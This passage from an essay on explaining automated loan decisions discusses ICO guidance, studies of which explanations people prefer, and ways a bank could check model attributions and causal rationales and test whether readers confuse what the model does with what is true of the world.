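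This is good advice for making decisions, but it could produce unfaithful explanations. The ICO wants staff to pick out the correlations they think reasonably explain the outcome. If a reviewer rejected the carer anyway and left the employment gap out of the letter because it seemed a poor reason, the candidate would never learn what had counted against them. It would be better to report every important input the model used, and then how the reviewer judged it: "The gap in your employment lowered your score. We gave this no weight because you were caring for your family." A reviewer who wrote this would also have to find another reason for the rejection or reverse it.

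ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* also helps with choosing a rationale. It says that mortgage applicants expect reasoning that matches established lending standards, which favours the underwriters' rule. When a decision is urgent, people are more likely to want to know its consequences and whether the system is safe. When the reasoning is very complex, as it can be in medicine, some people would rather have an expert, such as their doctor, judge it for them.

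Organisations don't have to follow this guidance, which ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes as good practice rather than a statutory code. Hackston's *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance* (2021) dates it to May 2020. It is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 12 May 2026 the regulator has had a duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The code will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator was still gathering evidence for the code in October 2026.

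### How much detail people want

One objection to this approach is that it makes letters longer. Someone who has just been refused a loan may not want to read about the difference between a model and the world, and labeling the two separately would add more text.

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) used conjoint analysis to study which explanations people prefer. In this marketing method, people choose between products that differ in several ways at once, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each difference matters. The explanations compared here had three or six inputs, used specific inputs or broad categories, and took the form of a counterfactual or a ranked list. In one study, 216 people in the United States judged explanations of refused loans and targeted adverts. In another, 960 people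 judged explanations of loans that a lender had granted or refused.

For refused loans in the first study, six inputs had an average value of 0.461 and three had −0.461. In the standard model for such choices, the probability of choosing the longer of two otherwise identical explanations is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.461+0.461)}}\approx 0.72$$

A person with average preferences would choose six inputs over three about 72% of the time, and specific inputs over broad categories 66% of the time. A bank should write "savings of £300", for example, rather than "financial circumstances". For adverts the preference went the other way, with 59% for categories such as "sports websites" over the names of particular sites.

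Counterfactuals were unpopular when the lender had granted the loan, but after a refusal people liked them about as much as the lists. This result supports including one in the second version of the savings letter, though a counterfactual would add little to an approval letter.

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people in the United States to rank six styles of explanation for one of six decisions. Overall, people preferred a complete explanation that listed all the causes, and they felt it gave them the best understanding of the decision, but they found it harder to pick out the important information. When the decision was a refused loan, people instead preferred two shorter styles, a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had got the loan.

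These results don't support a rule that shorter is better, but they don't settle the objection. Both studies measured what people liked, not what they understood, and Ramon and colleagues asked participants to choose on behalf of an imaginary customer. The longer explanations mostly added more inputs, not reasons or labels. Some people in Ahn and Alikhani's study also preferred explanations with inputs they already believed were important, such as income, so people may prefer an explanation because it is familiar.

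The objection is strongest for professionals. The Colorado screeners spent five to ten minutes on each case. They wanted information about the child and showed almost no interest in how the model worked. They would probably find a label on every sentence a nuisance.

A compromise is to show the model's sentence first and put the rationale behind a question. Ahn and Alikhani suggest a clickable "Why is this feature important?", which would keep the page short. But readers who don't click may make up their own reason, and they may be the ones who feel surest they already know why.

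### Checking the text before anyone reads it

The bank should check the sentences about the model first, because these checks take little effort. It can rerun the applicant's case with savings of £1,200 and confirm that the prediction rises from 65 to 80. It can also replace her savings, and then her income, with values from randomly chosen past applicants. The average prediction should rise more when the bank replaces her savings than when it replaces her income. An automatic check can then compare the values and directions in every letter with the model's records.

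Another test is to replace the prediction model with one that doesn't use savings. Any new letter that still attributes the prediction to savings is wrong. The sentence about unexpected bills should be as true as before, because nothing about borrowers has changed. If changing the prediction model makes a language model produce a different "fact" about borrowers, the bank should stop using that language model to write rationales.

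To check the rationales, the bank could ask two underwriters to independently write down which way each input should affect repayment, and why, before they see any scores. A third person would look for evidence on each reason in published studies and the bank's own data. The bank could then mix the real rationales with deliberately false ones and ask other underwriters to judge them. If these underwriters approve most of the false ones, their approval is weak evidence that the real ones are correct.

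Some rationales will pass these checks and still not fit a particular applicant. Someone with little money in the bank might have insurance that covers her payments, so an unexpected bill is less of a danger. The ICO wants staff to check for this kind of mismatch in each case.

### Finding out whether readers confuse the claims

Asking people whether they liked or trusted the explanation won't reveal this. The bank could instead tell participants that a relative has given the applicant £900, bringing her savings to £1,200, and ask two questions. Would the model's prediction rise? Would she become more likely to repay? The right answers depend on what the participants have read:

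| What participants read | Would the prediction rise? | Would she be more likely to repay? |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses savings, and savings help people through emergencies | Yes | Yes |
| The model uses savings, but steady work explains why savers repay | Yes | No |
| The model uses savings, and nobody knows why savers repay | Yes | Can't tell |
| The model ignores savings, but savings help people through emergencies | No | Yes |

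A participant who treats the model and the world as the same thing will give the same answer to both questions. This is correct in the first row, so a test would detect the mistake only in the other three.

The bank would also need to split participants into groups to tell what caused any improvement. One group would see only the sentence about the model. Another would also see the 34-word causal rationale from the table of four versions. As a placebo, like the random numbers in the Airbnb charts, a control group would see 34 words that mention savings but don't say why they matter, for example: "Savings are the money that people hold in their accounts when they apply. Applicants enter the total on page two of the form, along with the name of the bank that holds each account."

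If the rationale and the empty text work equally well, the reason made no detectable difference, and any benefit probably came from the extra length or from drawing attention to savings. A fourth group would see the real rationale with the labels "What the model did" and "Why this may matter", to test the objection about burden. The bank should record everyone's reading time as well as their answers.

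Such a test needs a lot of people. Suppose 60% of one group answer a question correctly and the bank wants to detect a rise to 70% in another. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353$$

people if each answers one question, or about 1,400 in all four groups. Asking each person about several applicants would reduce this number.

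The bank should also include cases where the model's prediction is wrong, and put the questions to loan officers as well as applicants. An officer could answer both questions about the £900 correctly and still follow a bad recommendation because the letter is well written. If the labels slow readers down without helping them answer the questions, the bank can drop the labels and keep the two claims in separate sentences.
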